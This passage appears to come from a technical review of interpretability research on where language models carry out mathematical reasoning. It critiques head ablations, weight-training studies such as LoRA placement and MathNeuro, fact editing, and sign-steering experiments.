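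Park and colleagues defend zeroing as a deliberately severe test. In a pilot on the smaller distilled model, they instead replaced the outputs of five heads with their averages. Accuracy on AMC fell from about 60 to about 50 percent whether they replaced emergent heads or base-model heads, so the gentler method didn't distinguish the groups either.

They also multiplied the outputs of some heads in the base model by a constant. Halving the outputs of heads that emerged during GRPO on GSM8K raised the MATH-500 score from 56 to 63 percent and lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 percent. Increasing the outputs by 30 percent also raised the MATH-500 score, to 60 percent, and lowered the AIME score, to 3.3 percent. If the heads supported a particular skill, one would expect increasing their outputs to have the opposite effect to halving them. It seems more likely that any disturbance of these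 heads shifts the scores. The AIME result is also based on only 30 problems, so a fall of 10 points is a difference of three answers.

### New heads in unchanged layers

Nepal and colleagues found that the critical layers stay largely the same after post-training. The appearance of dozens of new heads is consistent with this, partly because a circuit includes only heads with a connection above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, a head whose strongest connection rises from 0.09 to 0.11 counts as new, although its influence has hardly changed. Removing its layer might lower accuracy by almost the same amount before and after training.

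A real change in which heads matter needn't change which layers are critical, either. A layer's importance depends on all its heads and on its feed-forward block, and in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B the feed-forward block accounted for most of the damage. Training could change which heads pass information to such a block without moving the calculation. Park and colleagues' circuits are consistent with this. After distillation, the circuit kept about two thirds of the base model's heads and all of its feed-forward blocks.

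Nepal and colleagues removed layers while models generated full solutions, mostly in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, while Park and colleagues traced how a solution begins, mostly in smaller ones. Comparing the findings directly would require separately removing the emergent heads, the same number of random heads from the same layers, and the entire layers, all from one model before and after training.

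Qwen3-8B can solve a problem with or without a long chain of thought, depending on the prompt, so Park and colleagues could compare the two modes without changing the weights. They found no heads that were active only with the chain of thought. The circuits for the two modes largely overlapped, and the one for direct answers was larger. Yet the chain of thought raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30 to 80 percent. Evidently, a model can gain a great deal by using much the same heads over many more written steps.

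## Which weights carry the ability, judged by training and deleting them

Researchers have also tried to locate mathematical ability through training. Some check which weights change most when a model gets better at mathematics, while others train one type of weight, freeze the rest and measure the improvement. The results conflict. One study attributes nearly all reasoning to attention's output projection, but several others find that training feed-forward weights works better than training attention.

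### Why training might divide the work

Attention and feed-forward blocks start with random weights and no assigned tasks. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) propose that they take on different roles because feed-forward blocks learn simple patterns sooner. For example, if a prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", a model can guess "the" from the word "to" alone, which Chen and colleagues call a distributional association. To answer "Mary", the model has to use earlier parts of the prompt, which they call in-context reasoning.

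Their synthetic task combines the two. Each training sequence contains several copies of a trigger character, say q. Each copy is followed half the time by an answer that differs between sequences, and half the time by a noise token that is the same in every sequence. The sequence ends with q, and the model must predict the next token. If the answer in one sequence is m and the noise token is #, the best prediction is 50 percent m and 50 percent #. The model can learn to predict # from q alone, but it has to look back at earlier tokens in the sequence to find m.

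Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this task. It learned to predict the noise token within very few steps and the answer more slowly. By the end of training, attention in the second layer went only to places where the answer followed the trigger. Removing that layer's feed-forward block raised the probability of the answer to about 98 percent, so the block had been adding probability to the noise token.

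They explain the order by gradient noise, the random variation in the training signal between samples. For a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, they calculate how strongly each part favours the noise token after a single training step on m sequences. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms,

feed-forward: η_f · α, with an error of about η_f / √m

attention: η_v · α / N, with an error of about η_v / m

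where α is the proportion of noise, N is the size of the vocabulary and the two η are learning rates. The feed-forward layer reads only the last token, which is always q, so every sequence teaches it the same association. Attention begins by averaging over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal by a factor of N. It therefore needs roughly N sequences before the signal stands out from the error, while the feed-forward layer needs only a few. A higher learning rate doesn't help attention, because it magnifies the error too.

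Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise, training pushes attention more strongly towards the answer than towards the noise. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) proves that a similar division can last until training converges. However, the proof fixes the form of the weight matrices in advance, and the paper gives an example in which ordinary gradient descent does not reach that form. The architecture does not require the division either. When Chen and colleagues left out the feed-forward blocks, attention learned both kinds of prediction and stored the noise in a separate part of its value matrix.

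To look for the same division in real models, they replaced some feed-forward matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only a matrix's strongest patterns. After "Madrid is located in", this lowered the probability Pythia-1B gave to "the" from 50 to 3 percent and raised that of "Spain" from 8 to 30 percent. The order of learning matched too. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, Pythia-1B favoured "the" after about 10 steps of pre-training and the right name only after about 2,000.

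On mathematics, the approximations helped when the prompt contained one worked example but not when it contained the standard eight. With one example, GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.0 to 66.1 percent for Phi-3 and from 44.7 to 46.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. With eight, it fell slightly for Phi-3, from 82.7 to 82.3 percent, and from 56.0 to 53.8 percent for Llama. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains come from removing misleading associations. The approximations may instead have made it easier to pick up the solution format from a single example, since better reasoning should also have helped with eight.

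"Reasoning" in this theory also means finding the right token in the text, which is more like fetching 12 and 8 than multiplying them. Once attention has brought both numbers to the last position, their product is 96 in any text. Multiplying them therefore resembles the fixed associations that feed-forward blocks learn quickly, although neither set of proofs covers this case.

### Training with one component frozen

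Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested the division more directly by training small Llama-style models from scratch with some weights frozen at their random starting values. In one version they froze the feed-forward blocks. In another they froze the query and key matrices, though attention still responded to the text. A third version, MixiT, used the same random attention pattern for every text.

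| Task | Fully trained | Frozen feed-forward blocks | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | not given | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieving the value paired with a key | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of earlier tokens | 100% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |

The model with frozen feed-forward blocks had half as many trainable weights as the fully trained model, which partly explains why it memorised less. But it also stored less per trainable weight, 1.13 bits compared with 2.98. Freezing the queries and keys removed few trainable weights but still reduced storage to 2.25 bits per trainable weight. Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks do most of the memorising but attention helps.

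MixiT can add ten-digit numbers without learning where to attend, probably because both numbers always have ten digits, so each digit is always in the same place and the trainable weights can learn to work with the fixed mixture of digits they receive. In a word problem, the numbers can be anywhere, so the model has to retrieve them first, and MixiT fails at retrieval.

The experiment therefore separates finding numbers from adding them, but it doesn't show that feed-forward blocks do the adding. MixiT's value matrices were trainable, so its attention layers could still learn to transform the digits they passed on. Testing addition with frozen feed-forward blocks would have been more informative.

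### The claim for the output projection

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) hypothesise that attention's output projection, the matrix that writes the heads' combined result into the residual stream, is the most important module for reasoning and perhaps the only one responsible for it. They suggest that the other modules mainly support conversation. Their evidence comes from four tests.

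They first compared the weights of Qwen and Llama models with those of versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each type of matrix they measured the size of the change,

‖W(after) − W(before)‖

In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the output projection changed at least twice as much as any other matrix, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model it came second. The result for the larger models is more striking given the sizes of the matrices. A feed-forward matrix in the 32-billion-parameter model has about five times as many entries as the output projection, so it would have had the larger total change if every weight had changed equally.

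But a large change in weights can have little effect. For example, doubling a layer's value matrix and halving its output projection leaves the output of attention unchanged. The distilled models also differ from the originals in the length and style of their answers, not only in mathematics.

For the second test, Shao and Wu replaced matrices in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those from a distilled model, without further training. With the distilled output projections, the model's accuracy on the 30 AIME 2024 problems rose from 6.7 to 20.0 percent, close to the distilled model's 23.3 percent. It solved none of the problems with the distilled query, key and value matrices, and produced nonsense with the distilled feed-forward blocks.

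The rise from two problems to six could easily be chance. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the transplanted feed-forward blocks run with attention layers they were not trained with. The nonsensical output shows that the two sets of weights are incompatible, but the distilled blocks may still contribute to reasoning in their own model. At 7 billion parameters, transplanting the output projections made answers longer but not notably better. Shao and Wu attribute this to mismatched normalisation weights, yet transplanting those as well didn't help.

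They therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions while freezing different parts of it. In every version they also trained the normalisation weights and the token vectors at the input and output, because training otherwise failed to converge. GPQA Diamond, in the last column, is a set of difficult science questions.

| Trained in addition to normalisation | Trained parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
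|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Token vectors | 1.5 billion | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| Token vectors and output projections | 3.2 billion | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Token vectors and all attention matrices | 5.6 billion | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| All weights | 32.8 billion | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

The paper's best evidence comes from training the output projections alone, which gave about three quarters of the full improvement on MATH-500. Also training the other attention matrices added nothing on that benchmark. On the science questions, training the output projections gave only a third of the full improvement, so something outside attention evidently matters for those.

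The experiment shows that changing the output projections is enough for most of the mathematical gain. But the table has no row for feed-forward weights alone, so training 1.7 billion of those might have worked just as well.

In the last test, Shao and Wu set one type of matrix at a time to zero in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, and judged the model's reply in a conversation. The model produced nonsense without its query, key or feed-forward matrices, but still replied sensibly without its output projections. They conclude that conversation depends on queries and keys but not on output projections.

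That conclusion can't be right, because queries and keys affect the residual stream only through the output projection. If the model can converse without output projections in those layers, it doesn't need their queries and keys either. Setting the queries to zero is more harmful because every head then attends equally to all the positions available to it and adds a meaningless average to the stream, whereas setting the output projection to zero adds nothing. The comparison shows that bad attention output is worse than none. It doesn't test the hypothesis's main prediction, that a model without these output projections would fail at mathematics.

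Shao and Wu acknowledge that they tested few model families and benchmarks, relied on qualitative judgement for some results, and have no theory of what the output projection does in reasoning. They also describe their conversation results as weaker than the others.

### Where small adapters work best

Experiments with adapters supply the comparison missing from Shao and Wu's training test. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

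W′ = W + γBA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072. Since adapters can go on any matrix, researchers can train attention and feed-forward weights separately, using the same number of parameters for each.

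*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compares attention and feed-forward adapters of similar size in Llama-3.1-8B. The attention adapters (rank 256, 0.25 billion parameters) did clearly worse than the feed-forward adapters (rank 128, 0.24 billion parameters), and adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones didn't help further. The attention adapters must have included the output projection, because at equal rank they had about half as many parameters as the feed-forward adapters, and without it they would have had only a third.

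Much of this evidence comes from supervised training on instructions and reasoning, which was judged by how well the model predicted the text. The most direct evidence about mathematics comes from reinforcement learning on the MATH dataset, where the model was rewarded for correct answers. Feed-forward adapters again did better than attention adapters, and about as well as adapters on both.

This counts against the idea that the output projection is the only place to train reasoning, but it doesn't show that feed-forward blocks do the reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that, early in fine-tuning, the layers with the most parameters tend to have the most influence on what the model learns, and most of a model's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks.

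A smaller experiment, *Is Attention Enough?*, found no such disadvantage. Its author fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 25,000 worked solutions, three times with adapters on attention alone and three times with adapters on every layer's attention and feed-forward matrices. GSM8K accuracy rose from 84.5 percent to an average of 90.6 percent with attention adapters and 90.1 percent with both. The author had decided beforehand to treat differences below one point, like this one, as inconclusive. The experiment did not test feed-forward adapters alone, so it shows only that attention adapters can be enough for this model and task.

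Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, choose where to put adapters by measuring how strongly each matrix already responds to the task:

score = ‖Wz‖ / ‖Wr‖

Here z is a vector that the matrix W receives when the model reads a problem, and r is a random vector of the same length. A score of 1 means the matrix responds no more strongly to the problem than to random input. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the query and key matrices averaged about 2.6 on mathematics, the output projections 0.9 and the down projections (the last matrices in the feed-forward blocks) 1.05. Hayou and colleagues put adapters on the matrix types with the lowest scores, on the theory that these have adapted least to the task and most need training.

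They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematical problems with adapters in different places, then tested it on GSM8K.

| Matrices with adapters | Adapter parameters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 0 | 65.5% |
| Query, key and feed-forward gate (highest scores) | 6.9 million | 71.4% |
| Query, key and value | 7.2 million | 72.1% |
| All feed-forward matrices | 11.0 million | 73.6% |
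| Value, output and feed-forward down (lowest scores) | 6.9 million | 74.5% |
| The same, with a higher rank | 10.8 million | 75.0% |

The best combination includes the output projection, which partly supports Shao and Wu's hypothesis, but it also includes a feed-forward matrix. The query, key and value matrices are usually labelled "attention", which is misleading here because that version left out the output projection. Its poor results are therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

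Placement also mattered less than the training itself. Even the worst placement achieved about 60 percent of the best one's improvement, and the differences among the top three are small enough to be chance. The gap was wider in supervised training, where the same model reached 69.5 percent with adapters on the query, key and value matrices, 75.0 percent with feed-forward adapters and 75.4 percent with the lowest-scoring combination.

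### Thirteen trained numbers

If many placements work, the next step is to ask how much of the model has to change at all. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method splits each frozen matrix W into three factors, U, Σ and V, which describe its strongest directions, and then mixes those directions slightly differently:

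W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The matrices P are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v. The smallest versions share one set of these numbers among all the adapted matrices, in both attention and feed-forward blocks. Adjusting any of these numbers therefore changes the whole network at once, so the result can't show where the ability is located.

The result suggests that most of the ability was already in the model. Twenty-six bytes can hardly teach a model arithmetic, but they can change how it uses what it already knows. Some of the original 15-point gain probably came from matters such as answer format rather than better mathematics, because the starting score depended heavily on the set-up. In a second set of experiments, the same model started at 88.2 percent on GSM8K and reached 91.8 percent with 13 trained numbers, compared with 91.7 percent after full training.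 On the harder MATH-500 problems, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 64.6 to 74.6 percent, and full training raised it to 78.2 percent.

Such small updates worked much better with reinforcement learning. With supervised training on written solutions, 13 trained parameters brought the model only to 83 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model learn every detail of a solution, including irrelevant wording, whereas the reward carries only information about success. In a rough calculation for its own MATH experiment, Thinking Machines Lab estimates that 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each provide at most 320,000 bits, if each solution provides one bit for right or wrong. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

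The amount of new material also matters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) found that standard low-rank adapters did substantially worse than full training on programming and mathematics. Its experiments used far more text, either about 100,000 pairs of prompts and responses or 20 billion tokens. A small update may be enough to bring out an ability, but learning a large body of new material takes a larger one.

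### Why the place that changes need not be the place that computes

A network with just two weights illustrates the problem. Suppose that

y = w₂ · w₁ · x

with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, so that y = x. A small change in w₁ affects y a hundred times as much as an equal change in w₂, so plain gradient descent will change w₁ a hundred times as much. Comparing the weights before and after training would therefore credit w₁. But setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so the network needs both. If training has to double the output, it can also succeed with either weight frozen, by raising the other to 0.2 or to 20. An experiment that trained only w₂ would then seem to locate the ability there.

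A part of the model that already works well may need no training. If the neurons that calculate 12 × 8 are reliable, training can improve the model's solutions by making it write out that step or check the result. Training would then change the weights that influence how the solution proceeds, while the multiplication would stay in the same neurons. This fits Nepal and colleagues' finding that the critical layers remain largely the same after post-training. *PLoP*, which uses low scores to choose matrices, is also consistent with this, since the best matrices to train were those that responded least to mathematics beforehand.

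Training one layer can also change what later layers do. An adapter on a feed-forward block in layer 5 alters the residual stream that every later layer reads, so it could improve which numbers a head in layer 15 fetches without changing that head's weights.

A researcher could restore the original output projections in a fully trained model and measure how much of the improvement disappears, then do the same with the feed-forward blocks. This would reverse Shao and Wu's transplants, which moved trained weights into the original model. It would show which changes the improvement depends on, but it could not locate abilities the model had before training.

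### Deleting the weights that mathematics uses most

To locate the abilities a model already has, researchers can delete individual weights from the finished model. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, call their method for choosing the weights MathNeuro. It builds on an earlier pruning method, Wanda, which gives each weight the score

S = |W| · ‖X‖

where W is the weight and ‖X‖ is the overall size of the input it multiplies. For example, a weight of 0.2 with an input of size 50 scores 10, while a weight of 2 with an input of size 1 scores only 2. A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if its input is strong. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights to make a model smaller. MathNeuro instead looks for the highest-scoring ones, adding up each weight's scores over a sample of mathematical problems.

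Many of these weights are important for all text. When Christ and colleagues deleted the top weights for mathematics, the models also failed at reading comprehension and general knowledge. They therefore listed the top weights for one of those other tasks and removed them from the mathematics list. If weights a, b, c and d score highest on mathematics and b, c, e and f score highest on reading, the method keeps only a and d. This discards anything mathematics shares with reading, such as a weight that helps to find numbers in any text, so the remaining weights may be a small part of what mathematics needs.

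The experiments covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the method selected between 1.5 and 1.8 percent of all weights, and deleting them removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. Accuracy on reading comprehension and on the general test MMLU fell only about as much as after deleting the same number of random weights. Lists of weights selected using different samples of at least 100 problems overlapped by about 95 percent. Weights chosen on GSM8K also mattered for other mathematical tests, including MATH, but tests of common sense and ordinary text prediction were mostly unaffected.

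This is good evidence that the selected weights matter more for mathematics than for the other tasks, but what they do is less clear. In an example from Christ and colleagues, the model's solution to a word problem is incoherent after the deletion, while its answers about reading passages remain coherent. Of these tests, only GSM8K requires a written solution, so the deletion may harm long answers in general as well as mathematics.

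The random control is also a fairly weak test, because most randomly chosen weights have low scores and contribute little. A stricter control would delete an equal number of weights that rank high for reading but not for mathematics. If the model then lost most of its reading ability but kept its mathematical ability, the case for specialised weights would be much stronger.

Christ and colleagues also strengthened the selected weights, multiplying them by 1.1 in the smaller models and 1.01 in the largest. This improved performance by 4 to 17 percent on GSM8K and 5 to 35 percent on MATH, with no meaningful loss on the other tasks. The GSM8K figures need some caution because they come from 200 test problems and are the best results from several selection sizes. Strengthening random weights sometimes helped too, though less consistently.

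The selected weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, partly because the method takes the same percentage of top weights from every layer before subtracting those used for the other task. The even spread mainly shows that mathematics and reading share a similar proportion of their top weights at every depth. Christ and colleagues take it as a sign that the model encodes mathematical reasoning throughout its layers, which seems to conflict with the discovery of a few critical layers in larger models. But a few layers could still matter far more than the others. Deleting the selected weights from one layer at a time would test this.

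## Whether acting at a located site changes the answer

Deleting a component can show that a model needs it. The evidence is mixed on whether finding where a model makes a decision also lets researchers change the decision there. Strengthening selected weights raised mathematics scores somewhat, but an early test, on facts rather than calculations, counted against the idea.

### A warning from editing facts

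By 2022, researchers could change a single fact in a model by editing its weights. One method, ROME, alters a matrix in one feed-forward block so that the model completes "Paris is located in" with a false country. Its designers chose the layer by causal tracing. They added noise to the vectors for "Paris" so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the normal outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. The layers that restored the most probability seemed the natural place to edit the fact.

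Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, which they measured as

rewrite score = (P′(false) − P(false)) / (1 − P(false))

where P and P′ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

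This is partly because ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that can't be the whole reason, because tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

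Their explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have written. Tracing finds where the model carries a fact, but a researcher may be able to override that fact by editing a different layer. By the same reasoning, a researcher might make a model write 60 after "12 × 8 =" by changing a layer that has nothing to do with multiplication.

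### One wrong sign in a long calculation

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, examined the question in mathematics, using steering instead of weight editing. They studied solutions in which the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

One of their tasks is to calculate the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix. The solution expands the determinant into four terms whose signs alternate: plus, minus, plus, minus. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus before the third term, −4 × 30, which turned −120 into +120. It then added 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 correctly and answered 323 instead of 83. The other task is integration by parts, which uses the rule

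∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

Every application of the rule brings in another minus sign that the model can lose or misplace.

The study covers Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Language-model judges kept a faulty solution only if its first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Agarwal and colleagues also collected correct solutions and marked a comparable sign in each. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and directions and 2,253 new ones for testing. Before testing each model, they fixed their predictions and the results that would count as a pass, and 23 of 29 predictions passed. Using new cases and fixed predictions is good protection against picking the most striking layer and then reporting its effect on the same problems.

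For every measurement, the researchers feed the model its own solution up to the token before the sign, so that the preceding text stays the same, and then read or change the activations at that one position.

### The sign becomes readable late

At each layer they applied the logit lens and recorded the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's. They excluded cases with a final lead below 2 logits. In the remaining faulty solutions, the lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the network. This happened in 72 percent (Gemma) to 97 percent (Phi-4) of cases on determinants, and in 70 percent (Gemma) to 100 percent (Phi-4 and Qwen) on integrals.

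Late peaks have little to do with mistakes, since correct signs peaked just as late, except for Gemma on determinants. On 48 plain subtractions, which the models almost always got right, four of the five models peaked in the last quarter of the layers every time, most often at the last layer. Candidates for the next token tend to become readable late in ordinary text too, so late peaks may occur whenever a model writes a token.

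Agarwal and colleagues go further and argue that the model also determines the sign late, because a sign determined earlier would be visible in the middle layers. The lens can't establish this, because it can miss information present in another form, as it did with the operator in GPT-NeoX-20B.

The lens can also show a decision too early. In the Qwen solution above, minus already led by 4.82 logits before any layer had run. The token just before the sign was a closing bracket from the mathematical notation, and its starting vector favours minus whatever the problem. The lead disappeared in the middle layers and returned only near the end. All 28 of Qwen's early peaks in faulty determinants followed this pattern. For every early peak in the five models, Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the layer from which the written sign stayed ahead. In 26 of 703 faulty determinants, the lead both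 peaked and settled before the last quarter of the network. They didn't apply this check to late peaks, so the count may leave out other signs that settled early. In Phi-4's faulty determinants, the median lead was already 4.2 logits halfway through the network.

### Layers that favour minus and layers that amplify

Direct logit attribution then showed which feed-forward blocks increase the written sign's lead. A few late blocks stood out in most models: layers 77 and 79 of 80 in Llama, 75 and 78 of 80 in Qwen, 58 and 60 of 62 in Gemma, and 37 to 39 of 40 in Mistral. In Phi-4, the researchers chose layers 37 and 39 of 40, but many others also contributed. The researchers selected layers only from the last quarter of each network, though the profiles over all layers also show the largest contributions near the end.

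Two blocks at a similar depth can have different effects. In faulty determinants, layer 75 of Qwen raised the lead of minus by an average of 1.74 logits when the model wrote minus, and lowered the lead of plus by 0.72 when it wrote plus. The layer favours minus in both cases, and Agarwal and colleagues call such a layer a "stamp". Layer 79 of Llama raised the lead of minus by 1.13 when the model wrote minus, and the lead of plus by 2.99 when it wrote plus. It is an amplifier, meaning that it strengthens whichever sign is already ahead.

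If an amplifier such as layer 79 strengthens plus in one solution and minus in another, the vector it receives must already differ between the two, so at least part of the choice of sign happens before that layer. The amplifiers are therefore evidence against the idea that the late layers decide the sign.

Every fixed layer they found favours minus. One possible reason is that written mathematics puts a sign before negative results ("−67") but usually not before positive ones, so far more answers begin with a minus sign than with a plus sign. Nobody has counted this in the training text, but some evidence suggests that the preference comes from pre-training. In the base version of Qwen, layer 78 already favoured minus whichever sign came next, and instruction tuning strengthened the preference. Wrong minuses also outnumbered wrong pluses by about two to one in the faulty solutions.

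The labels are not always stable. Layer 58 of Gemma favours minus in faulty determinants but amplifies in correct ones and in integrals. In all the models, mostly the same late layers contribute to correct and wrong signs, so they help write signs in general and are not specific to errors.

### Removing the parts that write the sign

The researchers zeroed individual attention heads in the late layers at the position just before the sign. In the new cases, removing a single head never changed the lead by much more than half a logit, and it never changed which sign was ahead. Zeroing all the attention in Qwen's layer 77 didn't change which sign was ahead either. Gemma's integrals were a partial exception. In the first batch, removing all the heads that favoured the wrong sign lowered that sign's lead by 1.64 logits, compared with 2.86 for the chosen feed-forward layers.

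Attention must still matter in earlier layers. The right sign depends on which term of the expansion comes next, and a feed-forward block at a closing bracket cannot count the preceding terms because it processes only its own position. Some heads have to move that information to the bracket, but the experiment removed only late heads, so it could not identify them.

For the feed-forward blocks, Agarwal and colleagues removed only the part of a block's output that distinguishes minus from plus. Outside Llama, doing this in any single layer lowered the lead by 0.63 logits at most. Removing it from five layers together had a clear effect in some models:

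| Model | Fall in lead, determinants | Fall in lead, integrals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.25 | 7.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.52 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Removing five random layers usually lowered the lead by less than 0.7 logits. For Phi-4 on determinants, however, it lowered the lead by 2.70 on average, more than removing the chosen layers did. When removing layers one at a time has little effect but removing them together has a large one, several layers probably contribute the same preference, much as in the experiments on self-repair.

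The wrong sign often still had the highest logit even after its lead fell sharply. For Llama on integrals, the average lead fell from 14.6 to 7.5 logits, but the sign changed in only one of 21 cases.

### Steering the sign

To change the sign, the researchers subtracted a direction from the output of two late feed-forward blocks. They built the direction d from the difference between the output vectors for "−" and "+", adjusted it for the final normalisation and scaled it to length 1. The steered output is

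m′ = m − α(m · d)d

Suppose a block's output m has a component of 4 along d, in favour of minus. This component becomes 0 with α = 1, −4 with α = 2 and −8 with α = 3. The main results use the strongest setting, α = 3, which makes the block favour plus twice as strongly as it had favoured minus, rather than only removing the preference.

The table shows how often this changed a minus sign in the new cases and the share of faulty solutions in which the lead peaked late.

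| Model and task | Late peaks | Changed in faulty solutions | Changed in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70 of 93 (75%) |
| Gemma, integrals | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) | 63 of 150 (42%) |
| Mistral, determinants | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Mistral, integrals | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) | 71 of 91 (78%) |
| Llama, determinants | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 74 of 76 (97%) |
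| Llama, integrals | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen, determinants | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 49 of 123 (40%) |
| Qwen, integrals | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 50 |
| Phi-4, determinants | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 2 of 137 (1%) |
| Phi-4, integrals | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) | 0 of 93 |

The effect depends on the direction, since a random direction of the same size changed only one sign in 923 faulty solutions across both batches. It is less surprising that steering works, because the direction comes from the output vectors and, in several models, one of the two blocks is the last in the network. Subtracting the direction there lowers the score of minus almost by definition. The highest figure, 93 percent, also comes from only 14 cases.

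The method could not serve as a repair because it changes correct minus signs about as readily as wrong ones, and in Llama's determinants far more readily (last column). The direction represents minus without distinguishing wrong minus signs from right ones. Steering a model this way throughout a solution would change many correct signs for every wrong one it fixed. Qwen's integrals are the only case where steering changed a good share of the wrong signs and none of the correct ones.

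Another possible intervention is to replace an activation instead of subtracting a direction from it. Agarwal and colleagues replaced a block's output in faulty solutions with its average over correct ones. In Llama's layer 79, this changed 27 of 189 signs. The number fell to 8 when they averaged only over correct solutions with the same written sign as the faulty one. Most of the apparent repair therefore came from including solutions where the model had written a plus.

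They also conclude that, conversely, injecting the error signal breaks correct answers. The actual transplants hardly support this, since averages from faulty solutions broke none of 130 correct determinant signs in Llama and at most one in Qwen. The large effect they cite, 79 of 107 signs broken in Mistral, again comes from subtracting the minus direction.

All of these results concern one sign in a replayed solution. The team couldn't score complete steered solutions at scale, partly because strongly steered solutions often had no readable final answer, so it is unclear how often changing the sign would have led the model to the right determinant.

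### Why Phi-4 hardly moves

Phi-4 has the highest proportion of late peaks and the lowest rate of changed signs. Agarwal and colleagues present this contrast as their central result. They predicted it before the final tests, based on what they saw in the first batch.

The main reason is how strongly Phi-4 favors the wrong sign. In faulty determinants, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits in Phi-4, or odds of about 54 million to one, compared with roughly 0.5 to 7.5 logits in most of the other models' cases. The strongest steering cut Phi-4's lead to about 0.58 of its original value. That would leave 10.3 logits, or odds of about 30,000 to one, so the model still writes minus.

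Steering lowered the lead in Phi-4's determinants by an average of 8.8 logits, more than in any other model. In Mistral it lowered the lead by only 0.7 logits but changed a third of the signs. The number of changed signs depends on both the site's influence and the model's initial confidence, and initial confidence seems to matter more in this comparison.

In Phi-4, too, the contribution to the wrong sign in determinants is spread across many blocks. Fifteen late feed-forward blocks contribute, and the two steered blocks supply only 19 percent of the total. Removing all fifteen lowered the wrong sign's lead by just 1.34 logits. Much stronger steering (α = 12) at layer 37 alone changed 12 of 57 signs in the first batch, but the effect of such a large intervention is little evidence of how the model normally chooses the sign.

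Phi-4 is the best-localised model only if localisation means that the lead peaks somewhere in the last quarter of the network. By the narrower standard of how much of the effect comes from one or two layers, Phi-4 would rank near the bottom, and its resistance to steering would be expected. The study shows convincingly that a late peak on the lens doesn't predict control, but it is less convincing about localisation in general.

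Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that layers with a fixed preference are easier to steer than amplifiers, but their table is evidence against this. Llama has the clearest amplifier and Qwen has the clearest fixed layers, yet steering changed a larger share of wrong signs in Llama on both tasks.

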